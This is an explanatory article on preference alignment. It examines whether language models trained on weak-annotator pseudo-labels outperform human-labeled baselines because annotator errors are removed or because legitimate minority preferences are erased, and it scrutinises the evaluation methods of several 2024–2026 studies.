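# When Self-Training Beats Human Labels: Removing Annotator Error or Erasing Legitimate Disagreement

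## Preference labels, self-training and the human-labeled baseline

Preference alignment is the stage of training that adjusts a language model toward responses people judge to be better. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually also training to imitate example answers. Alignment relies on human judgments, or labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore used only a fraction of the human labels and trained a model on that fraction to supply the rest. In some of these experiments, the final model scored higher than one trained entirely on human labels.

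When self-training beats human labels, the labeling model may have corrected annotators' mistakes, or it may have overwritten the choices of people who disagree with the majority. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how labels are used to train a model.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Developers ask annotators to compare responses rather than grade them because grading is harder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute score.

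Preference labels used in training carry less information than the judgments annotators make. As Lambert explains in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators on Anthropic's early Claude work rated each pair of responses on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Training then used only which response they preferred, not how strongly. Both responses may also be wrong, since the label records only which one the annotator liked better. Studies in this area often use the project's public dataset, HH-RLHF (for "helpful" and "harmless").

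To learn from comparisons, developers need a formula that connects them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that response A beats response B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

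A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

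Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It gives each response to a prompt the score

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to that prompt, $p_0(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the new model to that copy. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is the reward-model loss with this score in place of $r$:

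$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks against the label. Swapping the label reverses the direction of the update.

### Self-training and its yardstick

Self-training means training a model on labels produced by another model, or by an earlier version of itself, that first learned from a smaller set of human labels.

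1. Annotators label some of the pairs, and a model learns to predict their choices.
2. That model labels the remaining pairs, picking in each the response it scores higher. A label that a model assigns instead of a person is a pseudo-label.
3. The final model trains on the pseudo-labels, with DPO or a similar method.

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to label data and to learn from it. They trained it on a small labeled share of the data, had it label the rest, kept only the pairs on which its confidence was at least 80%, retrained it on the enlarged set, and repeated the process. The confidence filter matters because, as they point out, a model retrained on all of its own labels does not improve. With one-sixteenth of the original labels, their largest reward model averaged 84.2% accuracy on a standard benchmark,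 compared with 86.2% for a version trained on all of them.

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) gave the labeling to a separate weak annotator, a small model that is trained on some human labels and then labels the remaining pairs. Their annotator had 125 million parameters and labeled data for models ten to a hundred times its size.

To judge the outcome, Tao and Li trained a second model of the same size on the same pairs, using the original human labels. This second model is the human-labeled baseline, which is trained on human labels for every pair and compared with the self-trained model. "Every pair" can mean either the pairs that a model labeled or the whole dataset. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) typically gave the weak annotator 30% of a dataset's human labels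 and had it label the other 70%. In their main comparisons, they trained the baseline on human labels for that 70% only, so the two final models saw the same pairs with labels from different sources. In a further comparison, they gave the baseline human labels for the whole dataset, and a win over that baseline is harder to explain.

The comparison with the full baseline is harder because that baseline has every human label the weak annotator learned from, plus more than twice as many others. The weak annotator had no better source than those labels, and it does not reproduce them very well. Tao and Li found that its choice matched the human label on 60.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With the better training method that Afzali and colleagues used, the average was about 65%. On HH-RLHF, their figures imply that the weak annotator contradicted the human label on more than 40,000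 of roughly 119,000 pairs. If the human labels were all correct, over a third of the self-training labels would be wrong. Yet with confidence weighting, which gives a pair more influence the more confident the weak annotator is in its label, the self-trained models beat even the full baseline in most of the comparisons.

Self-training beats human labels often enough to need an explanation, but not always. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested pseudo-labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Human judges preferred the model trained on pseudo-labels under one training loss, but they preferred the model trained on the original labels under DPO.

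Part of the explanation may be that the weak annotator already learned something about language in pre-training. The rest is probably that a small model trained on tens of thousands of individual choices cannot reproduce the particular reasons behind each one, so it learns what most of them have in common and drops what is left. The dispute is over whether the dropped part was annotator error or legitimate disagreement.

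### Two readings of a changed label

In an invented example, a user writes that their mother died in the spring and that they had kept putting off a visit, and asks whether going would have made a difference. A blunt response answers that a visit would not have changed the illness, that it would probably have meant something to her, and that it is too late to change that now. A gentle response offers sympathy, explains that this kind of guilt is common after a death, and asks what she was like. Some annotators will prefer the gentle response because they think comfort comes first. Others will prefer the blunt one because the user asked a real question and the gentle response dodges it.

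Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs like this, each labeled by one annotator, and the gentle response wins 70 of them. A weak annotator that has learned this pattern may well mark the gentle response as better in all 100, which would change 30 labels.

On the error-removal reading, those thirty annotators skimmed, misread or misclicked, and the final model now learns from cleaner data. On the erasure reading, they meant what they marked, and the final model now learns from data that no longer shows their preference for a straight answer. The relabeled dataset is the same in both cases. Bradley–Terry does not separate them either, because a 70% win rate corresponds to a score lead of about 0.85 whether 30% of people firmly prefer bluntness or everyone prefers gentleness and slips 30% of the time. The same dataset can also contain both errors and real preferences, and then the question is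 how much of the disagreement comes from each.

Tao and Li lean toward the view that self-training removes annotator error. They took the pairs on which the weak annotator contradicted the human and scored both responses with a gold reward model, a separate reward model that serves as the judge in an experiment. The weak annotator's choice scored higher in 44.3% of these pairs, which they take as a sign that human annotation is unreliable. In one of their examples, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The weak annotator chose a response that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human chose one that asked whether the user meant health benefits or, more specifically, nutrients. The list scored 6.82 and the question 3.25. The human may have chosen carelessly, but many people like an assistant to find out what they mean before it answers, and they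 would make the same choice if asked again.

Afzali and colleagues describe preference datasets as prone to noise "due to the subjectivity of human judgements", which groups differences of opinion with mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that annotators may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy or tone differently, and that treating all the resulting disagreement as error risks losing the variety of values the data could have captured. Their argument is about how to build datasets and includes no experiment on self-training, so it gives a reason to worry that relabeling erases legitimate disagreement but doesn't show how often this happens.

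### Error, disagreement and indifference

A label error is a label that its own annotator would withdraw on reflection, such as a slip or a misreading. Legitimate disagreement occurs when people who understood the task give different labels and would stand by them. Xu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction using the term "human label variation", and they count labels that come from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or trouble with the interface as errors. Under both definitions, whether a label is an error depends on the annotator who gave it, not on whether it matches the majority.

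Careful people who share an understanding of the task still disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They attributed the disagreement to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts were similar. But some of this disagreement may not reflect considered differences of judgment, because people may choose arbitrarily between near-identical texts.

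A third possibility is that the annotator had no settled preference. Anthropic's eight-point scale has no midpoint, so someone who found two responses equally good still had to lean one way. In *Lecture 8* of a course built on his book, Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the comparison is framed. Such an annotator would neither withdraw the label nor defend it, so reversing it with a pseudo-label doesn't correct a mistake or override anyone's view.

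### How far model-made labels have replaced human ones

Model-made labels are already common, though most do not come from weak annotators. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert recounts that feedback from AI models became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. Price is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. This feedback comes from a large general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, whereas a weak annotator learns from part of a single human dataset.

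According to the 2026 version of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, synthetic data has "largely won" as the source of the example answers that models imitate before alignment. The book describes the picture for preference labels as "more mixed" because academic studies find that synthetic labels perform comparably, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) likewise describes human feedback as central to current training, although developers also add synthetic data based on written specifications of how a model should behave.

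Nobody has published the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds little transparency about the process in general. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many human judgments were overruled in training a widely used system.

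Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from the early debates, which is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than synthetic preference data. The rule favors relabeling only to the extent that the variation in human labels is noise, and Lambert lists whether it is noise as one of the field's open questions.

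## How models trained on a few human labels beat models trained on all of them

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), which Afzali and colleagues published in March 2026, changes ordinary preference training in two ways. It replaces most of the human labels with a weak annotator's labels, and it weights pairs by confidence, so some have far more influence than others. Either change could explain why the resulting models score higher, but only the first bears on whether the human labels were wrong.

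### How the weights work

The weak annotator starts as a small pre-trained language model, either Meta's OPT-125M or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. Afzali and colleagues replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model on 30% of a dataset's human labels with the reward-model loss, so the weak annotator is in effect a very small reward model.

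Tao and Li built their annotator differently, by training a small model with DPO and comparing responses by the DPO score $s(y)$. When Afzali and colleagues rebuilt that version from OPT-125M, its choices matched held-out human labels on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs. Their own version matched 63.8%, or 63.2% when built from Qwen. Increasing the annotator's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters helped surprisingly little, raising agreement from 62.5% to 65.7%, averaged over three sets of labels. About a third of the human labels seem hard to predict from the text at any of these sizes.

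For each remaining pair, the annotator's choice outscores the other response by some gap $d$, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a probability $\sigma(d)$ that the choice is the better response. The weight of the pair is

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(d) - 0.5\big).$$

Since $d$ is never negative, $\sigma(d)$ runs from 0.5 to 1 and $C$ from 0 to 1. If the annotator assigns its choice a probability of 51%, the pair gets a weight of 0.02. At 75% the weight is 0.5, and at 95% it is 0.9.

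The strong model, meaning the larger one that the researchers want to align, first learns to imitate the winning responses and then trains on the pairs. With DPO, the loss in this second stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,C \cdot \log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The only difference from ordinary DPO is the factor $C$. It can multiply other losses, and Afzali and colleagues also tried it with two variants of DPO: IPO, which guards against overfitting, and rDPO, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong.

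An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the annotator gives its choice a 75% chance of matching the human label on half of the pairs and a 53% chance on the other half, and that these confidences are accurate. Its choice then differs from the human label on 36% of the pairs, about the rate in HH-RLHF. Each pair in the harder half has a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.5 in the easier half, so the harder half supplies only 11% of the total weight.

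Some pairs should drop out of training. Afzali and colleagues printed a few cases in which the annotator and the human disagreed. In one, both responses read "You're welcome," but the human still marked one as better. The annotator picked the other, with a weight of 0.03. In another case, a user asked which foods curb the appetite. The human preferred a response about staying hydrated and exercising, while the annotator preferred one that named salads, whole grains, beans and nuts, with a weight above 0.99. The human label looks like a mistake, and training now strongly favors the opposite choice. Other confident reversals are harder to defend. When a user asked how to make a neighbor's dog float away on balloons, the annotator favored a response that recommended getting proper training first, with a weight of 0.91.

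### Thirty percent of the labels against all of them

The method's main result comes from comparing it with the full baseline. Each score is the percentage of test prompts on which a gold reward model rated the final model's response above one from the model before preference training. The first two rows are the two halves of HH-RLHF, and TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries.

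| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, 30% and weighting | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, 30% and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpful | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Average | 66.4 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 70.6 |

Self-training won seven of the eight comparisons and lost on the combined HH-RLHF data with OPT. Qwen's average depends heavily on the helpful data, where the 12.3-point gain makes up more than half of the total.

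Afzali and colleagues also report that a model trained with only 20% of the human labels beat the baseline on HH-RLHF, 70.3 to 69.7. That baseline is lower than both full-label scores for HH-RLHF in the table, and the 20% model would have lost to either. The scores of human-labeled models vary elsewhere too. OPT-1.3B, trained on human labels for only the 70% of HH-RLHF that the weak annotator labeled, scores 71.5 in one comparison and 64.4 in another. Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.1 and 61.8. By the descriptions, each pair of scores is for the same model, yet the gaps are larger than most of the winning margins.

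Every result comes from a single training run, which Afzali and colleagues attribute to the cost of the experiments. They divided the test prompts into thirds and found that scores typically varied by 1 to 5 points between thirds. This shows roughly how much the scores depend on the choice of prompts, but not how much they would change if the models were trained again.

Beating the full set of labels is also easier than "30% against 100%" suggests, because the last 30% of the human labels added little. On HH-RLHF, they raised the score of models trained on human labels from 71.5 to 71.9 for OPT-1.3B and from 71.1 to 72.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. On TL;DR, they raised it by 0.5 and 2.2 points. A method that beats human labels by a few points on the same pairs will therefore usually beat the full set too.

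Models trained with confidence weighting did consistently beat models trained on human labels for the same pairs. Afzali and colleagues ran 18 such comparisons with larger models and all three losses. Six used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, although the results list them as human. The weighted models won 11 of the 12 comparisons that used real human labels. Models trained on unweighted pseudo-labels won 6 of the 12, so pseudo-labels alone were no better than human ones. But the unweighted labels came from Tao and Li's less accurate annotator, so weighting was not the only difference.

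That even split is itself odd, because those unweighted labels agreed with the human ones barely more often than coin flips would. If they were just human labels with random errors added, the models trained on them should have done much worse. Either they capture something useful that individual human labels obscure, or training on the human labels helps these models so little that the results are easy to match.

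The advantage of weighting may also depend on the size of the strong model. On HH-RLHF, the weighted Qwen models beat those trained on human labels by 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion, 4.1 at 7 billion and 1.8 at 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues point out that a larger model starts out better and has less room to improve. The OPT models show no steady decline on the same data. If the Qwen trend continued, though, little of the advantage would remain at the size of today's leading models.

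### Better labels or clearer pairs

The main experiments compare unweighted human labels, unweighted pseudo-labels and weighted pseudo-labels. Afzali and colleagues did not test the obvious fourth combination, human labels with the same weights, there or in the appendices. It would have taken little extra work, because the weight depends only on the gap between the annotator's two scores and so can multiply a human label as easily as a pseudo-label. They also did not train on only the human labels for pairs where the annotator was confident.

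Without that control, the gain may come from favoring clear pairs rather than from better labels. If so, weighted human labels would do about as well as weighted pseudo-labels, and the wins would be weak evidence about annotator error.

Some other results from Afzali and colleagues suggest that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. Before settling on weights, they trained models on only the pairs with the most confident pseudo-labels. The scores below are averages over the harmless, helpful and combined data.

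| Training data | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Pseudo-labels, all pairs | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Pseudo-labels, most confident 30% of pairs | 70.0 | 66.9 |

Replacing the labels with pseudo-labels gained 1.0 and 0.4 points, and discarding 70% of the pairs gained another 3.3 and 6.1. The two effects aren't fully separate, because the pseudo-labels that remain are probably also the more accurate ones. These gains come from the experiments with the lower human-labeled scores. With the higher ones, replacing the labels would have reduced the score on HH-RLHF.

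A test with a milder weight supports the same conclusion. Afzali and colleagues tried using $\sigma(d)$ itself, which never falls below 0.5, so no pair counts more than twice as much as another. With this weight, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.1 on the combined HH-RLHF data, below the 71.1 it reached with human labels on the same pairs. On the helpful and harmless halves separately, the milder weight still beat the full set of human labels, so beating them does not always require nearly removing the uncertain pairs.

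Tao and Li, who used no weights, came closer to the missing control. The gold reward model gave OPT-1.3B an average score of 2.2 before any training, 4.63 after training with human labels for HH-RLHF, and 4.84 after training with their annotator's pseudo-labels for the same pairs. When they trained only on pairs whose human labels matched the annotator's, the score was 4.78, compared with 4.57 for human labels on a random selection of the same size. Selecting pairs without changing any labels thus recovered 0.15 of the pseudo-labels' 0.21-point advantage.

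These gaps are too small to rely on heavily, and the evidence better supports the view that the pipeline as a whole ties with human labels than that it beats them. Over five random splits of the data, the models with pseudo-labels averaged 4.81 and those with human labels 4.67. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, so both standard deviations were more than twice the gap. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it rated the pseudo-label and human-label versions about equal for all five strong models tested. Pseudo-labels had a larger advantage with Mistral-7B, scoring 7.90 to 7.19, but their score fell to 7.27 when a different small model did the labeling.

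Tao and Li showed that the annotator's disagreements with the human labels differ from ordinary noise. They trained OPT-1.3B only on pairs where the annotator contradicted the human, using the annotator's labels, and its score still rose from 2.2 to 4.0. When they reversed the human labels on a random selection of the same size, the score fell to 1.5. The likely reason is that the annotator mostly contradicts people on close pairs. If both responses are decent, a model can learn from imitating either one, and labeling the other as worse does little harm.

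### A test that changes only the labels

As a preparatory step for their main experiment in *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared original and altered labels on the same pairs, without weighting any of them. They trained a reward model on every human label in a dataset, then reversed each label that did not match the reward model's ranking. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then trained one model on the original labels and one on the altered labels, and measured how often each beat the starting model.

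With the altered labels, the win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the HH-RLHF gain is too large to result from the choice of prompts, but the TL;DR gain could easily be chance. So favoring clear pairs can't be the whole explanation, at least on HH-RLHF, because the model's labels did better there on the same pairs.

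Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more wrong labels than they introduced. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The AI judge was instructed to rank responses as most people would, so reversing a quarter of the labels toward the common pattern would improve the model's ranking whether the reversed labels were mistakes or minority preferences.

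A smaller experiment fits poorly with the error-removal explanation. Afzali and colleagues also trained on Reddit data in which the label is whichever of two comments got the higher vote score. One voter's mistake should matter much less there than one annotator's mistake in HH-RLHF. Yet across four forums and two model sizes, models trained on unweighted pseudo-labels averaged 55.8, against 53.9 for models trained on the vote-based labels, and weighting raised the average only to 56.6. Vote totals have other problems, since they depend on who happened to see a comment. But pseudo-labels may also help for some reason other than removing mistakes, for instance because a simpler pattern is easier to learn.

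### Six percent of the labels, with help from the rest

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), the method Xu and colleagues were preparing for, works in rounds and focuses human effort where a model is likely to be wrong.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a written description of the task.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. Where it strongly agrees with a label, GPT-4o was usually right. Where it disagrees, GPT-4o was often wrong.
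3. The method reverses the labels that the reward model rejects most firmly and sends people the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The reward model retrains on the human answers, each repeated four times, and on the labels it agrees with most. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

At the end, the reward model labels the whole dataset, and the final model trains on those labels with DPO. Xu and colleagues used human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR. The final models beat their starting model 58.1% of the time on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for the human-labeled baselines. On HH-RLHF, using GPT-4o's labels alone gave 49.2%, and applying the same number of human labels to random pairs gave 52.5%.

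RLTHF therefore beats a full-label baseline, but the "human" labels throughout were the altered ones. This makes the baseline harder to beat, since the original labels gave only 51.0% on HH-RLHF. It also undermines the 6% figure, because the human answers RLTHF received came from the altered set, and producing that set took a reward model trained on 100% of the human labels. A company that had paid for only 6% of the labels could not have produced it. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes, but they used existing datasets and did not collect new labels to test this.

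The human labels still improved accuracy. In a version with the cheaper GPT-4o mini and no human input, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds. With human labels, it reached 87.7%. Accuracy here means agreement with the altered labels, so it partly measures how well the method reproduces the earlier reward model's preferences.

### Where the labeling model runs out

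He and colleagues, whose reward models learn from their own confident labels, came close to a full-label baseline without beating it. Besides the result with a sixteenth of the labels, they trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on a quarter of the labels. Its average accuracy was 52.4% on those labels alone, 62.5% after self-training and 65.8% with all the labels, so self-training closed about three quarters of the gap. For the larger Llama3-8B, it closed almost nine tenths. Most of the remaining gap was on the benchmark's difficult conversations, where accuracy was 59.2% after self-training and 65.4% with all the labels. A confidence filter might be expected to do worst there because it leaves out the pairs that the model finds hard, but this one gap is weak evidence because the score on those conversations fluctuated between rounds.

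A labeling model also passes on the balance of the labels it learned from. Afzali and colleagues trained weak annotators on different mixtures of the helpful and harmless data, then had each one label the same evenly mixed set, so the strong model saw the same pairs every time. Compared with an even mixture, training the annotator on 80% harmless data lowered the strong model's helpfulness score by 3.1 points, and training it on 80% helpful data lowered the strong model's harmlessness score by 4.4 points. Whatever is underrepresented in a small labeled set is likely to remain so across the much larger set of pseudo-labels.

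Afzali and colleagues had the weak annotator label new responses that the strong model kept writing during training. The annotator failed at this because it had learned to rank the responses in an old dataset, and the new ones looked different. On HH-RLHF, the final model scored 55.1, compared with 85.3 when a ready-made reward model of the same size did the labeling. On TL;DR, the model trained with the weak annotator scored 46.2, worse than before preference training.

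Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, avoided this problem by having the model label its own responses and updating it each round. They first trained Mistral-7B with DPO on 2,000 labeled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. The model then wrote two responses to each of several thousand new prompts, chose between them with its own score $s(y)$, and trained on the resulting pairs. It did this three times, with new prompts each time. During training, the method softened the labels on the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence.

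The final model beat GPT-4 on 15.4% of test prompts, after a correction for response length. Zephyr-7b-β, which starts from the same base model and uses all of UltraFeedback's labels, beat GPT-4 on 11.8%. Zephyr is not a matched baseline, because it is an existing public model that was not trained on rounds of its own new responses. This training step matters more than the labels, since writing and labeling new responses raised the win rate from 9.0% to 14.4%, while softening doubtful labels added only one more point. The comparison is not evidence about human error or disagreement, because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

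*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used no human preference labels. For each user request, a model wrote an ordinary response, then made up a similar but different request and answered that. Because the second response answers a different request, it is the worse response to the original, so the pair needs no human label. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, judged each pair up to 15 times with written reasoning, and the researchers trained it on judgments that reached the right verdict. They repeated this for five rounds.

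On RewardBench, the benchmark He and colleagues used, training raised the self-taught judge's score from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same kind of judge trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, scored 85.6%. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, about the same as the self-taught judge. Because no annotators labeled the self-taught judge's training pairs, its training didn't overrule anyone's label.

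The improvement was smaller on tests of predicting people's judgments. Accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 ratings rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and agreement with human judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Learning to spot a response that answers the wrong question seems to help only somewhat in predicting which of two reasonable responses people will prefer.

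## What the scores behind these comparisons measure

Whether self-training beats human labels depends on how a study scores the final models. People rarely did the scoring. Most results are based on a gold reward model, a large language model acting as judge, or agreement with existing labels.

| Study | Score | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Afzali and colleagues | How often the final model outscores its starting model | Gold reward models, with GPT-4 as a check |
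| Tao and Li | Average score of the final model's responses | A gold reward model, with GPT-4 as a check |
| RLTHF | How often the final model beats its starting model | An AI judge |
| He and colleagues | How often a reward model picks the labeled winner | The labels of the RewardBench benchmark |

### A judge that learned from pooled labels

A gold reward model is trained on preference pairs, so its scores reflect what most of those labels favored. In the example of the grieving user, 70 of 100 labels favor the gentle response. A reward model trained on those labels ranks the gentle response above the blunt one every time, whether the other 30 labels were mistakes or sincere preferences.

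A model that always answers gently gets a higher average score than one that is blunt 30% of the time. The judge gives the same score whether the 30 labels were slips or sincere. If they were slips, the higher score reflects an improvement for everyone, but if they were sincere, the improvement comes at the expense of the people who wanted a blunt answer.

For HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues used a judge from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the models on the 26 million that passed their curation (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Over 95% of the pairs are in English, and over 99% contain text written by language models. HH-RLHF is a widely used public dataset, so the pairs may include some of its labels.

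The curation favored agreement. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, annotators followed written guidelines for each pair instead of simply stating their own preference. They prioritized pairs that a language model had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs they could not decide. The second stage used only models. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with both a reward model trained on the verified human labels and at least one other model.

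Liu and colleagues list conflicts between groups of annotators among the sources of inconsistent labels, and they say the filter corrects or down-weights labels that contradict the gold reward model. They acknowledge that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences". The filter probably caught many real mistakes too, since they report 92% agreement for the labels it reversed. The second stage also rarely changed a label given by a person, because all the originally human-labeled pairs had gone into the first stage. Still, a judge built this way is poorly suited to detecting the loss of a minority view.

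The printed examples suggest that these judges may give lower scores to responses that ask clarifying questions. When a user asked how to keep a nature journal, the Skywork judge gave 15.44 to a response with direct advice and −7.88 to one that asked what kind of journal the user wanted. Tao and Li used a different judge, a version of Mistral-7B trained on a dataset called Unified-Feedback. In two of the four overruled pairs that they print with scores, the human had chosen a response that asked the user to clarify, and the judge scored it lower. A few selected examples can't establish a general pattern, but if this one holds, the judges repeatedly count people who like clarifying questions as wrong.

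Using several judges guards against the quirks of any one of them. GPT-4 favored the weighted models of Afzali and colleagues in 11 of the 12 comparisons with real human labels, and the one exception was also the only loss under the gold reward models. Tao and Li also found the same ordering with two other reward models. However, all of these judges give one verdict per comparison regardless of who is asking, and judges that share a majority preference will agree with one another about it. For HH-RLHF, the instructions to GPT-4 asked only which response was better "in terms of helpfulness and harmlessness".

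### Different starting models

Afzali and colleagues mainly use a score they call gold reward accuracy, which is how often each final model outscores its own starting model. The starting model has already been trained to imitate the responses that the labels marked as winners. People chose those responses for the human-labeled models, and the weak annotator chose them for the self-trained models. The two final models are therefore measured against different starting models.

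So a score of 75.2 against 71.1 means that the self-trained model improved on its own starting model more often than the human-labeled model did, but it does not show that the self-trained model's responses are better. Suppose the human-labeled model's average reward rises from 4.5 to 5.0 and the self-trained model's from 4.0 to 4.8. If each model's improvement is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, gold reward accuracy is 69% for the human-labeled model and 79% for the self-trained one, even though the human-labeled model gives better responses on average.

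Afzali and colleagues recognize that larger models have less room to improve on their starting models. The same reasoning applies to two models of the same size that started from different labels.

The distortion probably favors self-training, but only slightly, so it matters most for the narrow wins. Tao and Li scored responses in HH-RLHF, and the average was 5.77 for those that people chose and 5.63 for those that their weak annotator chose. A model that imitates the weak annotator's choices should therefore start slightly lower and have slightly more room to improve. The difference of 0.14 is small next to the 1.52-point gap between the responses people chose and those they rejected, and it should be smaller still with the more accurate annotator that Afzali and colleagues used.

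The starting model can also be too easy to beat. In two of the three Reddit examples that Afzali and colleagues print, it repeated an instruction about summarizing instead of writing a summary. A win there shows that the final model can do the task, but it is little evidence of whose preferences the model learned.

A direct comparison avoids the problem, but Afzali and colleagues report one only for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge preferred the weighted model's responses to the human-labeled model's on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets (harmless, helpful, combined and TL;DR). So the ranking holds for Qwen2.5-7B under that judge.

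The GPT-4 results may also avoid the problem. Their caption names the starting model as the opponent, but in the printed instructions the second response comes from a field called "chosen", the usual name for a dataset's winning response. If the dataset's responses were the opponent, every model was compared against the same responses, and the GPT-4 comparison is the fairer of the two.

### When the weak annotator overruled the human

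Tao and Li base their doubts about human annotation on the pairs where their weak annotator disagreed with the human. The weak annotator's choice got the higher gold reward in 44.3% of these pairs, which they describe as nearly half.

By the study's own measures, overruling the human made the label worse more often than better. The weak annotator's choice scored higher in 44.3% of overruled pairs and the human's in 55.7%, a difference too large to be chance with thousands of pairs. The average reward was 5.17 for the weak annotator's choices and 5.53 for the human's. GPT-4 favored the weak annotator's choice in 46% of cases.

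The main result is harder to attribute to error removal because the gold reward model scored the pseudo-labels slightly lower than the human labels, but scored the model trained on the pseudo-labels slightly higher. More accurate labels, as measured by this reward model, can't explain that advantage, so it must come from something else if it isn't due to chance.

The 44.3% also doesn't measure how often people made mistakes, because it would be the same if every human label were right and the judge were wrong on 44.3% of the pairs. It also gives tiny score differences the same weight as large ones. One overruled pair, two detailed explanations of pacemakers that scored 11.99 and 11.76, counts as much as the vegetable example, where the gap was more than 3 points.

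Many of the overruled pairs were close, at least for these judges. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to choose between the same two responses ten times and recorded how often it gave its more frequent answer. This averaged 84% on a sample of pairs where the weak annotator agreed with the human and 66% on a sample where they disagreed. Ten coin flips would average 62%, so GPT-4's choices on the overruled pairs were not far from random.

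Close scores from a judge don't mean that people are indifferent, though. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair that divides the population evenly gets equal scores, however strongly people feel. The overruled pairs could be ones that hardly anyone cares about, ones on which people have strong but opposite preferences, or a mixture.

### Existing labels as the truth

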